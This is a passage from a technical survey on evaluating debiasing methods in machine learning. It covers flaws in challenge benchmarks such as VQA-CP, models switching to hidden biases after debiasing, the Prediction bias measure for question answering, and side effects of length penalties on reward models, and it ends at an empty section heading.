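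*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark that leaves the training data of an existing dataset, GQA, unchanged. It divides GQA's evaluation questions into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and scores each model separately on the common and the rare answers within a group. It also has its own validation set. The extension of product of experts that had reached 52.0% on VQA-CP, against 40.1% for the baseline, lowered accuracy on GQA-OOD from 42.1% to 32.2% for rare answers and from 49.1% to 35.9% for common ones. Kervadec and colleagues had dropped one term of the method's loss because the method did better on GQA without that term. Two other debiasing methods also reduced both scores.

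*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which has nine test sets of rare answers, each built around a different cue, and an ordinary test set for the same model. A method called SSL, which uses mismatched images and questions to balance the training data, had raised VQA-CP accuracy from 41.57% to 57.59%. On the nine new sets, whether SSL appeared to help depended on the data used to choose the model. SSL beat the baseline by 0.24 points on average when the researchers chose the model on the test sets themselves, but it was 1.18 points worse when they used a validation set drawn from the ordinary distribution. Neither difference is large.

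Si and colleagues also checked 16 debiasing methods designed for VQA-CP against the three faults. For 14 of the methods, researchers had used the test set to select models, and for 15 they had retrained the model to report ordinary accuracy. Three of the papers with both faults appeared in 2021, after the critique. In 2023, Ma and colleagues still compared methods by their scores on the VQA-CP test set and the VQA v2 validation set, because few studies had used the newer datasets.

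Papers still used that pairing in 2025. *QIRL* (2025) lists the two scores side by side, and *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the same two datasets to support its new method. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the VQA-CP datasets the main benchmarks for studying bias in the field. A method reported with these scores may not invert anything, but the scores cannot rule out inversion.

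*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) shows the better practice. It trains on VQA v2, chooses models on VQA v2's validation set, and uses a range of shifted datasets only for testing. However, one of these is VQA-CP, whose test questions come partly from VQA v2's training set. The paper lists 219,928 VQA-CP questions, about as many as the full test split contains, so some of them were probably in the training data. That would make the VQA-CP score hard to interpret.

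The problem also occurs in other tasks. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared seven debiasing methods using the same network and tuning procedure on each dataset, and found that the results were highly sensitive to the choice of tuning data. On GQA-OOD, with all groups weighted equally, ordinary training scored 44.8%. The five methods given explicit bias labels scored between 24.1% and 39.3%, while the other two scored 45.1% and 46.9%.

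### Checks to apply to a reported gain

The most useful check is to score one trained model, without retraining, on both bias-aligned and bias-opposed data. Some loss on bias-aligned data is normal, because a model that stops using a cue also loses the correct answers the cue gave it. The sign of the gap between the two scores is more informative. In the first table, the difference between the two yes/no scores approximates the split gap, because the usual answer is mostly right in the held-out data and mostly wrong in the test set. It falls from 36 points for the baseline to −4 with a penalty weight of 5 and −20 with a weight of 12. The model with a weight of 12 still uses the first words of the question, but in reverse, to favor the less usual answer.

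An improvement on both the test set and held-out training data is much harder to explain away. Teney and colleagues report one for gradient supervision, a method that learns from counterfactual examples. With training and testing limited to "other" questions, the score rose from 43.33% to 44.70% on the test set and from 54.74% to 56.10% on held-out training data. These gains are small, but inverting the answer frequencies would not produce both.

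It also helps to know which data the researchers used to choose the model. Researchers disagree about what those data should look like. Kervadec and colleagues provide a validation set with the same kind of shift as the test set, so that researchers can tune for unfamiliar conditions without using the test questions. Si and colleagues object that a model's developers would not know the shift in advance. Their own results support this objection, since SSL also beat the baseline by 0.26 points when they chose models on shifted validation data. A separate validation set prevents tuning to particular test questions, but if it shares the shift, it still reveals which way the cue has moved.

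An ordinary validation set has the opposite weakness, because the cue predicts the label there and a model that follows it may look best. A set in which cue and label are independent avoids both problems. In a two-label task with balanced labels, neither following the cue nor opposing it does better than chance on such a set. If a paper's validation data are bias-opposed, its result supports little more than a claim about that known shift.

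A third check is to include baselines that cannot have learned the task, usually a model that sees only part of the input, such as the question without the image. This is not enough on VQA-CP, because a question-only model that follows the training frequencies does badly and makes the test look safe. Random answers scored 25.87% on yes/no questions, and the test's weakness showed only when Teney and colleagues inverted them. If a cue is usually wrong in a test set, the comparison should include a baseline built to answer against that cue. A program that always answers "non-entailment" scores 100% on the non-entailment half of HANS, so a gain on that half means little without the score on the other half.

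*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern version of this check. They train a language model on the text of four-fifths of a visual test set, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have scored every question. The model never sees an image. The training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, another visual test. One pattern the model could learn from the text is that more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". The training made almost no difference on MMMU, a test that requires a lot of knowledge.

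They also found that a video model trained on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates improved almost as much without the video (18.8 points) as with it (20.4 points). Running a debiased model without the essential part of the input is an easy way to check for the same problem. However, a low score on this check does not show that the test set is free of patterns a model could exploit. As Brown and colleagues note, a stronger model might find more patterns, and a text-only model cannot detect any that involve the image.

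Finally, a single overall score can hide where the gain came from. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, found that their improvement was extremely large on yes/no questions, from about 70% to about 90%, and concluded that language bias affects question types differently. Given the inverted baseline, gains on yes/no questions also deserve the most suspicion. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested the random-image penalty on "other" questions alone, its best result was a gain of 2.0 points on the test set and a loss of 2.3 points on held-out training data. Over all questions, the same method had appeared to gain more than 16 points. In natural language inference, the equivalent is to report scores separately for each label and each type of construction.

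### The case for challenge sets, and bias-amplified splits

Challenge sets are still useful. Teney and colleagues still regard VQA-CP as one of several useful benchmarks, and its original finding stands. The standard model's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 79% to 43%, which revealed a dependence on answer frequencies that an ordinary test set would not have shown. A low score on a well-made challenge set is good evidence of a problem, because a model that had learned the task would have done better. A high score is weaker evidence that a model has learned the task, because it could have reached that score in other ways.

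Challenge sets need someone to identify a bias and write or select examples against it. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose a way to make a difficult test from any existing dataset. They sort its examples into bias-aligned and bias-opposed, then create a "bias-amplified" split by removing the bias-opposed examples from the training set and testing only on bias-opposed ones. They argue for amplifying biases because filtering biased examples out of the training data leaves subtler biases behind, and it is harder to see how a model handles those.

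Three automatic methods sort the examples. The first treats an example as bias-opposed if a model gave its correct label a low probability throughout training. The second does the same with a model that is given only part of the input. The third groups examples that a trained model represents similarly and picks out those whose label is in the minority within their group.

With the third method, RoBERTa-large scored 71.9% on the bias-opposed test examples when trained on all of MNLI. It scored 50.5% when trained only on the bias-aligned examples, but its accuracy on the original test data barely changed. Training on a random subset of the same size still gave 71.9%, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the drop. Training only on the bias-aligned examples also lowered accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS from 56.5% to 2.9%.

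Debiasing hardly helped. Reweighting the examples with the method of Utama and colleagues for unknown biases raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7%, and a method that filters the training data raised it to 51.4%. This is not very surprising, because the split had already removed the bias-opposed examples it could identify, to which reweighting would have given more weight. Restoring 20% of those examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A bias-amplified split therefore tests whether a model can learn the task when almost nothing in its training data contradicts the cue, which is a stricter test than most debiasing methods are designed to pass.

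The automatic sorting behind these splits does not guarantee that a bias is involved, because an example that is hard for a model to learn may be mislabelled or just difficult. The splits also share VQA-CP's design, in which a cue predicts the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test. In a two-label task sorted by the third method, a model that always gave the minority label of an example's group would score 100% on the test examples. Its accuracy would be much lower on the original test set, where most examples have the majority label.

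## Check whether the model moved to another bias

Model C in the constructed example had only replaced the target bias with another cue. It is hard to tell how often real models do this on a dataset such as MNLI, because nobody has a complete list of MNLI's biases. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the biases themselves.

### Six tasks with a hidden bias

In each dataset, the model reads two sequences and chooses between two labels. A task feature fully determines the correct label. The training data also contain a target bias, which the debiasing method works against, and a hidden bias, which it does not address.

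Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, so that knowledge of language from pretraining can't affect the results. In the easiest, the model compares the first numbers of the two sequences. In the next, it compares the sums of their first five numbers, and in the hardest it decides whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks use English sentences. Lexical inference tests synonyms and antonyms, logical inference tests statements built from "and" and "or", and commonsense inference tests whether the model can work out who a pronoun refers to.

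The target bias is a particular word or number, and the hidden bias is an overlap between the two sequences. In lexical inference, for example, one sentence is "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the other ends in "illness". To plant the target bias, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed pairs. To plant the hidden bias, they put "What we think" or "What we believe" in front of each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in entailed pairs and different phrases in non-entailed pairs. These changes don't affect whether the two final words are synonyms.

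They trained BERT in the ordinary way and with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, and averaged the results over five runs. Because the task feature and the two biases are independent in the test data, they could compute the cue-following rate for the target bias as:

P(*m* | *w*) = Σₕ Σₜ P(*m* | *w*, *h*, *t*) × P(*h*) × P(*t*)

Here *w* is the target bias, *h* is the hidden bias, *t* is the task feature, and *m* means that the model's answer matches the label *w* points to. The formula averages the share of matching answers across combinations of hidden bias and task feature, weighted by how common each combination is. A model that doesn't use the target bias gets 0.5. Swapping *w* and *h* gives the rate for the hidden bias. A separate test set contains neither bias, so accuracy there depends on the task alone.

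The table shows some of the results, with the ordinary model's figure before each arrow and the debiased model's after it.

| Task and method | Target bias | Hidden bias | Accuracy with neither bias present |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, reweighting | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Divisibility, reweighting | 0.979 → 0.501 | 0.687 → 0.995 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Lexical inference, reweighting | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
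| Logical inference, reweighting | 0.847 → 0.492 | 0.637 → 0.904 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference, product of experts | 0.924 → 0.477 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 50.6% |
| Commonsense inference, confidence regularization | 0.924 → 0.683 | 0.727 → 0.652 | 50.2% → 49.8% |

In lexical inference, reweighting eliminated the model's reliance on the target bias, as intended. But the model then followed the hidden bias almost every time it was present, and it was no better at recognizing synonyms.

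A challenge set would have made this look like a success. A cue-following rate of 0.902 means that the ordinary model got at most about 20% of the examples right when the target bias pointed to the wrong label. The reweighted model would get about 50% of them right if the hidden bias pointed to the right label half the time. If the hidden bias still predicted the label on the challenge set, which is possible when the set's designers don't know about it, its score would be close to 100%.

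High accuracy on examples that contain neither bias doesn't rule out a switch to another bias. On logical inference, the reweighted model was right on 99.7% of these examples, so it could clearly do the task. But when the hidden bias was present, the model followed it 90% of the time.

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" increased reliance on the hidden bias. Reweighting and product of experts both increased it in all six tasks, but confidence regularization increased it in only three. In the other three, confidence regularization lowered the rate at which the model followed the hidden bias, from 0.606 to 0.563 in comparing sums, from 0.637 to 0.627 in logical inference, and from 0.727 to 0.652 in commonsense inference. It was also less reliable against the target bias. The model still followed that bias 68% of the time in commonsense inference, but only 41.8% of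 the time in lexical inference, which means it had begun to answer against the bias.

Accuracy on the clean test set rose by more than one point in only one of the 18 combinations, lexical inference with product of experts, where it went from 67.6% to 70.1%. In that combination, the model still followed the hidden bias every time.

### When there is no other bias to use

A model may fail to learn the task even when no other shortcut is available. The researchers tested this with versions of the datasets that contained only the target bias. On the easiest task, accuracy without the bias rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and to 95.2% with product of experts. On the two hardest tasks, all three methods greatly reduced reliance on the bias, but accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

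The researchers also measured difficulty by the number of bits needed to send a task's labels to someone who already has the inputs and can train a model on the labels received so far. Divisibility took about one bit for each of the roughly 16,400 test examples. Guessing takes the same number of bits, so the model had found nothing in the inputs that helped it predict the labels.

In such cases debiasing removes the only thing the model had learned. Its cue-following rate ends up near 0.5, the result people hope for, but the model is useless. More training data might have helped, since the commonsense task had only 2,080 training pairs and the divisibility task 5,000.

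### How far these results carry over

The data are artificial, so the rates in the table don't indicate how large a switch to expect on MNLI. The planted cues are easy to detect and always take the same few forms, while cues in real text vary and are usually less reliable. Real datasets also contain far more than two biases, so a model that stops using one might rely slightly more on many others, which would be harder to notice. But if a debiasing method can't prevent a switch under these simple conditions, it has no obvious way to prevent one in messier data.

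Some flaws of real data, such as wrong labels, may make switching more likely. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the lexical inference data. As the share of wrong labels grew, models trained with ordinary training or confidence regularization relied more on the target bias, while models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden one. Models trained on data with the biased examples deleted relied most on the hidden bias.

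BERT was already an old model in 2023, so the researchers repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, and report that it behaved similarly. This check is hard to interpret because the axis of their chart is labeled with the target bias, but the caption refers to the hidden bias.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

In a theory by Alavi, a model can switch to a second bias without learning anything new about it. The model is a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from a core feature, which defines the task, and from several shortcuts, each with its own strength. In one version, a feature's strength is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that it points to the correct label in training. Features that are right about 82%, 88% and 95% of the time therefore have strengths of 1.5, 2 and 3.

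The classifier's margin on a group of examples is:

margin = core strength + strengths of the shortcuts that point to the correct label − strengths of the shortcuts that mislead

The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Alavi removes a shortcut by randomizing it in every training input. This takes the shortcut's strength out of the sum and leaves the other strengths unchanged.

Suppose the core has strength 2 and the two shortcuts have strengths 1.5 and 3. The table gives the margins.

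| Group of examples | Nothing removed | Weaker shortcut removed | Stronger shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts are right | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the weaker misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Only the stronger misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

At first, the classifier is right on the group where only the stronger shortcut misleads, with a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. The weaker shortcut was helping the core outweigh the stronger one, so removing it lowers the margin to 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier gets the whole group wrong. Yet the worst margin in the table improves from −2.5 to −1.

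If the four groups are equally common, accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, and the cue-following rate for the stronger shortcut rises from 0.75 to 1. The classifier gives that shortcut exactly the same weight as before. (The hidden bias in lexical inference went from 0.750 to 0.999, but the close match is a coincidence.)

The order of removal matters. Removing the stronger shortcut makes every margin positive, because the core outweighs what remains. Alavi proves the general condition that the classifier is right on every group once the core is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts together. Not every bias has to be found, but checking the condition requires some idea of how strong the unknown ones are.

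The rule fits several results from the controlled tasks. BERT could not learn the divisibility task, so its core strength was near zero, and the hidden bias determined nearly every answer once the target bias was removed. BERT was good at comparing first numbers, and the hidden bias gained little on that task. Logical inference fits less well, because the model could do that task almost perfectly and still switched to the hidden bias. One reason may be that the cues in those datasets had no exceptions. In a second version of the theory, for data without noise, a feature's strength depends on how prominent it is in the input, and a planted phrase may be more prominent than a chain of "and" and "or".

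### Tests of the theory on neural networks

Neural networks aren't linear, so Alavi tested the rule on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border. Alavi trained the network with every combination of shortcuts removed and measured how each further removal changed accuracy in each group. The change was statistically significant in 72.5% of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those significant changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the removed shortcut had pointed to the right label and a remaining shortcut pointed to the wrong one.

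One prediction was wrong. Removing another shortcut should do no harm in groups where all the misleading shortcuts are already gone, but these groups lost 8.5 points. The network was weak at the core task, and using the remaining shortcuts had helped it avoid some mistakes.

The harm was much smaller with bird photographs and ResNet-50, a larger pretrained network. The two shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Fixing only the background would still produce a far better model, unless most images in deployment had misleading watermarks.

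These results partly address the objection that the theory is linear. In the cat and dog experiment, adding up the effects of single shortcuts predicted the accuracy of every group almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). However, Alavi placed those shortcuts independently of one another, while cues in language interact. For example, a negation can reverse what word overlap suggests. The theory also assumes that the removal is thorough. When Alavi edited half of the training inputs in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted drops occurred. Reweighting and product of experts don't edit inputs, so the rule applies to them only by analogy.

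### Cars, backgrounds and objects

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this problem "Whac-A-Mole" in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs in which a model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands in front of an urban or country background and beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each independently match the car 95% of the time, while in the test data each matches half the time.

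They measured three gaps, each the difference between accuracy on one kind of example and accuracy on data distributed like the training set. The table shows these gaps for four debiasing methods that received labels for the object but not for the background.

| Method | Only the object misleads | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −11.0 | −15.4 | −68.8 |
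| GroupDRO | −0.5 | −31.4 | −54.9 |
| DI | +2.8 | −36.1 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | +2.5 | −60.2 | −62.4 |
| DFR | −8.6 | −19.1 | −64.9 |

Every method reduced the object gap and widened the background gap. When the methods received only background labels, they reduced the background gap and widened the object gap. SUBG, which resamples the training data to balance the labelled groups, had the largest effect.

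Each gap covers only one group, so a wider gap does not prove that the background affects more answers overall. But the cue-following rates on balanced data can be calculated from the reported accuracies. With SUBG, the rate for the object fell from 0.66 to 0.51, while the rate for the background rose from 0.69 to 0.82. Average accuracy over the four groups fell from 74% to 64%. The controlled text tasks showed the same pattern, which appears here in more realistic images.

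The last column of the table shows that accuracy on the images where both cues mislead improved in all eight cases (four methods and two choices of labels), as Alavi's theory predicts. These were the hardest images for the ordinary model, so a paper that reported only worst-group accuracy could have presented many of these results as successes.

Methods that infer the bias automatically had the same problem. EIIL, for example, uses an early version of the model to infer which examples are biased. After one pass over the training data, the early model relied mostly on the background, so EIIL targeted the background, and the object gap grew from −11.2 to −24.7. After two passes, the early model relied more on the object, and the background gap grew instead, from −15.3 to −21.5. A bias-only model trained on a small sample might be just as sensitive to when training stops.

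Switching was common among the 12 configurations that didn't use bias labels. Nine widened at least one of the two single-cue gaps, two of them only slightly, and three widened neither. The four methods in the table narrowed every gap when they received labels for both cues. DI brought all three gaps to within 2.2 points of zero, but its accuracy on data like the training set fell from 97.6% to 89.0%. Li and colleagues' method kept all three gaps within six points by altering both cues in the training images, which also requires knowing what the cues are.

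Li and colleagues also showed that a hidden bias can go unnoticed in a popular dataset. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have Chinese watermarks. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Their evidence that debiasing made this bias worse is weaker. After training to reduce reliance on texture, adding a watermark raised accuracy on carton images by 36 points instead of 30, but the class has only 50 test images, so the difference is three images.

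### Biases that survive reweighting

If hidden biases are the problem, working against thousands of cues at once might help. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. For SNLI, they took 3,866 words and searched for weights on the training examples that would make each word equally common with every label. They did the same for two other datasets, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) and QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?). The average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 on QNLI, and from 0.154 to 0.047 on QQP. On MNLI, where single words were already less biased, the search made the imbalance worse.

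They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on examples where a word appears with its usual label and those where it appears with an unusual one. On SNLI and QQP, the model was still more accurate on examples with the usual label, by far more than chance would explain. On QNLI, it showed only a weak difference before reweighting and no clear difference after. Smaller networks trained from scratch also showed the bias on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the whole cause.

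Serrano and colleagues suggest that the bias had moved to two-word phrases. They sampled 200 of these phrases from each dataset and found that balancing the single words had made the phrases less balanced. On SNLI, the average imbalance of the phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. This is worse than the switching Alavi describes, because the debiasing itself strengthened the other bias in the training data.

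The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the models used the phrases. Their results also have simpler explanations. Reweighting removed less than a third of the imbalance on SNLI, so some bias in the model is unsurprising. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, and giving a few of them more weight does not make them more varied. Their p-values show that a difference exists but not how large it is.

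### The same problem in language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers and has usually learned from people's preferences. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for length from the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with this penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. It is less certain that the model switched to a new bias, because short answers leave less room to express doubt.

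They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful fix from a switch or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The trained model writes answers unlike those in the set, and the new bias may appear only in those new answers. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule this out. They recommend checking the answers the model gives after training, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length. For an ordinary classifier, a fixed test set can reveal a switch if it varies the right cue, because the classifier does not influence which inputs it receives.

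Remedies other than length penalties can also backfire. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to correct the preference for long answers can invert that bias rather than introduce a new one, producing reward models that prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

Similar side effects occur with social bias. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten language models, targeting one type of stereotype at a time (gender, race, religion or profession). They measured all four types and found that reducing one often made others worse. Some of these changes may be noise, especially for religion, which had only 78 test items.

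### How to look for a switch

The first step is to list the other cues a model could use. These include cues reported in published analyses of the dataset and cues closely related to the target bias, such as phrases when the method targeted single words. For example, anyone who debiases a model against word overlap on MNLI should check whether it now relies more on negation in the premise, because about half of the training pairs that contradict the overlap cue have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

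The next step is to measure how often the original and debiased models follow each listed cue, using data where the cues are independent of the label and of one another. If such data aren't available, the tester can group the test examples by whether each cue is right or misleading and report accuracy for every group. The UrbanCars results show that average and worst-group accuracy are not enough. Both models are also worth scoring on examples that contain none of the listed cues. If the debiased model follows another cue more often than the original did, but is no more accurate on the examples without cues, it has probably switched to that cue.

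No algorithm can complete the list from the training data alone, because correlations don't show which features are shortcuts, as Eisenstein's restaurant reviews showed. Alavi proves this for two features that both predict the label. One person could say that the first feature defines the task and the second is a shortcut, and another could say the opposite, with the same training data. On examples where the features predict different labels, every answer that is correct for one person is wrong for the other, so a model that scores 90% by one person's definition scores 10% by the other's.

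## Split the test data by the bias and compare with external scores

Grouping test examples by a cue and scoring each group separately requires no new data and uses only the model's answers. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Think Twice* to build a measure called Prediction bias. They found that in many cases, debiased models with less Prediction bias did not score higher on out-of-distribution datasets, which are test sets for the same task from other sources.

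The task was extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. The training data came from SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

### How Prediction bias works

Prediction bias is a cautious version of the split gap. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Write a heuristic, a short program that expresses the cue as a number for each test question.
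2. Choose a threshold, and divide the questions into those at or below it and those above it.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group and score the model on them. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, find the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Subtract the top of the worse group's range from the bottom of the better group's range. If the ranges overlap, the result is zero.

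One of the cues is word distance, the number of words between the answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. Models tend to pick answers close to the question's words. For example, the question might be "Who founded the museum?" and the passage "Ada Brown, a retired teacher from a small fishing town, founded the museum that Tom Reed now runs." Eight words separate "Ada Brown" from "founded". Mikula and colleagues used a threshold of seven, so this question would go into the far group. A model that relies on the cue might answer "Tom Reed", which is only one word away from "museum".

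In an invented example, a model answers 84% of the near questions correctly and 70% of the far ones. With samples of 800, the near group's scores would mostly fall between 81.5% and 86.5%, and the far group's between 66.8% and 73.2%. Prediction bias is the distance between these ranges, 81.5 − 73.2 = 8.3 points, although the raw gap is 14. If the model got 80% of the far questions right, the ranges would overlap and Prediction bias would be zero, despite a gap of four points. A zero therefore means only that samples of 800 can't reliably detect the gap. A larger test set would not change this, because the sample size is fixed.

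The result is never negative, whichever group does better, so a model that has learned to oppose the cue can get the same figure as one that follows it. Reporting which group did better would distinguish the two. Also, Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds at which ordinary BERT's Prediction bias was largest, which may make any model they compare with it look slightly better.

### Debiasing methods with less bias and lower scores

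Mikula and colleagues wrote heuristics for seven cues and used six of them to compare debiasing methods. The seventh cue was the position of the sentence that contains the answer, on which ordinary BERT had no measurable bias.

They used resampling, LearnedMixin and confidence regularization to train BERT against each of the six cues. Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. Clark and colleagues' LearnedMixin extends product of experts by learning how much weight to give the bias-only model.

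The table shows Prediction bias in percentage points. Each debiased figure comes from a model trained not to rely on the cue in that row. The last column gives the same measure for people. SQuAD's validation questions have answers from three annotators, so Mikula and colleagues could score the annotators against one another.

| Cue | Ordinary BERT | Resampling | LearnedMixin | Confidence regularization | People |
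|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | 8.6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Keyword similarity between question and answer | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage that fit the question type | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Number of words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
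| Average | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Average change in out-of-distribution F1 | | −0.45 | −5.31 | +2.33 | |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The last row averages F1 over three datasets: NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into a search engine), TriviaQA (trivia questions), and AdversarialQA (questions annotators wrote to fool a model).

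On average, LearnedMixin reduced bias the most and confidence regularization hardly reduced it, but confidence regularization had the higher F1 scores. When confidence regularization was used against word-distance bias, for example, F1 rose by 2.8 points on average, and by 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions, while Prediction bias rose by 1.1 points. Mikula and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the rise in bias may be noise, but F1 still improved without any measured reduction in the bias that the method was supposed to remove.

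LearnedMixin's low average is also misleading. More than four-fifths of its total reduction came from answer length, where the gap between short and long answers fell from 12.5 points to 0.9. People have a larger gap, 13.6 points, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer should begin and end. Ordinary BERT's gap was therefore not evidence of a shortcut. LearnedMixin's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on the harder group, so it must have fallen by about ten on the easier group. Without answer length, resampling, the simplest method, has the lowest average bias at 2.1, compared with 2.6 for LearnedMixin, 3.1 for ordinary BERT and 3.3 for confidence regularization.

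The strongest evidence of a shortcut is for word distance, where BERT's bias was 8.6 points and people's was 0.3. Resampling reduced BERT's bias to 6.7, and the other two methods did not reduce it at all. Using a stronger model helped more than any of the three debiasing methods. RoBERTa-Large and T5-Large had biases of 4.8 and 4.7 without debiasing. Flan-T5-Large, which had been trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had a bias of 1.9.

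The changes in F1 came mostly from NaturalQuestions. Averaged over the six cues, confidence regularization gained 5.9 points on NaturalQuestions and 1.3 on TriviaQA, while LearnedMixin lost 13.9 points on NaturalQuestions and 1.9 on TriviaQA. Both methods lost about 0.2 points on AdversarialQA, the closest of the three to a challenge set, even though Mikula and colleagues had tuned some of the settings on it, using word distance as the target bias.

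### When the other dataset has the same bias

Mikula and colleagues suggest that the F1 scores are misleading because the out-of-distribution datasets share SQuAD's biases. The constructed example from earlier shows how this could happen. The baseline used the task feature on 20% of inputs and the cue on 40%, while model A used only the task feature, on 40%. Both guessed on the rest. On a dataset where the cue is right 80% of the time, their accuracies are:

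baseline: 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 72%

model A: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

Debiasing worked even though the score fell. Model A does better than the baseline only on datasets where the cue is right less than 75% of the time, and even a dataset from a completely different source may not meet that condition.

To test their explanation, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each of the other datasets and measured its Prediction bias on SQuAD's questions. For word distance, the bias was 4.8 points after training on SQuAD, 3.6 after NaturalQuestions and 5.2 after TriviaQA. The TriviaQA model was more biased than the SQuAD model on every cue that biased the SQuAD model. The AdversarialQA model was less biased, at 1.7 points for word distance, which supports collecting questions that a biased model gets wrong.

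This is good evidence that training on a different dataset does not remove the bias. It is weaker evidence that the cue gives correct answers on the other datasets' test questions, which would distort the scores. All of these models also share the same pretraining, which could explain part of the gap.

*Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020) measured the cues' usefulness more directly by training bias-only models on several datasets. One model saw only the sentence in the passage most similar to the question. It correctly answered 51.9% of the questions in SQuAD, 51.0% in NaturalQuestions and 41.6% in TriviaQA, but only 11.4% in NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. This shortcut is therefore about as useful on NaturalQuestions as on SQuAD.

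They also trained BERT on NaturalQuestions while debiasing it against four cues at once, and tested it on six other datasets. Average accuracy rose by 1.72 points with one version of their method and by 2.36 with the other. Accuracy rose by at least 1.19 points on every dataset except RelationExtraction, where it changed by −0.68 and +0.27 points. The bias-only models scored higher on RelationExtraction than on any other dataset. The one that was given only the most similar sentence got 57.6% there, compared with at most 25.9% on the other five.

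Wu and colleagues had predicted that debiasing would help least on a test set rich in the same biases. But the evidence comes from one dataset out of six, and the ordinary model scored 63.7% on it, far more than on any of the others. The pattern was also less clear when they trained on five datasets together. Accuracy then fell slightly more on RACE, a dataset of exam questions on which the bias-only models did badly, than on RelationExtraction.

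The problem also arises outside question answering. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a change of dataset can reveal reliance on a spurious cue. Under these conditions, a model with higher accuracy on ordinary data does not tend to have higher accuracy on the new data, because some of its accuracy came from a cue that now misleads it. The researchers audited the leading out-of-distribution datasets and found that the two accuracies still rise together on most of them, so those datasets are probably unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on spurious cues.

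### Ranking models by score and by reliance

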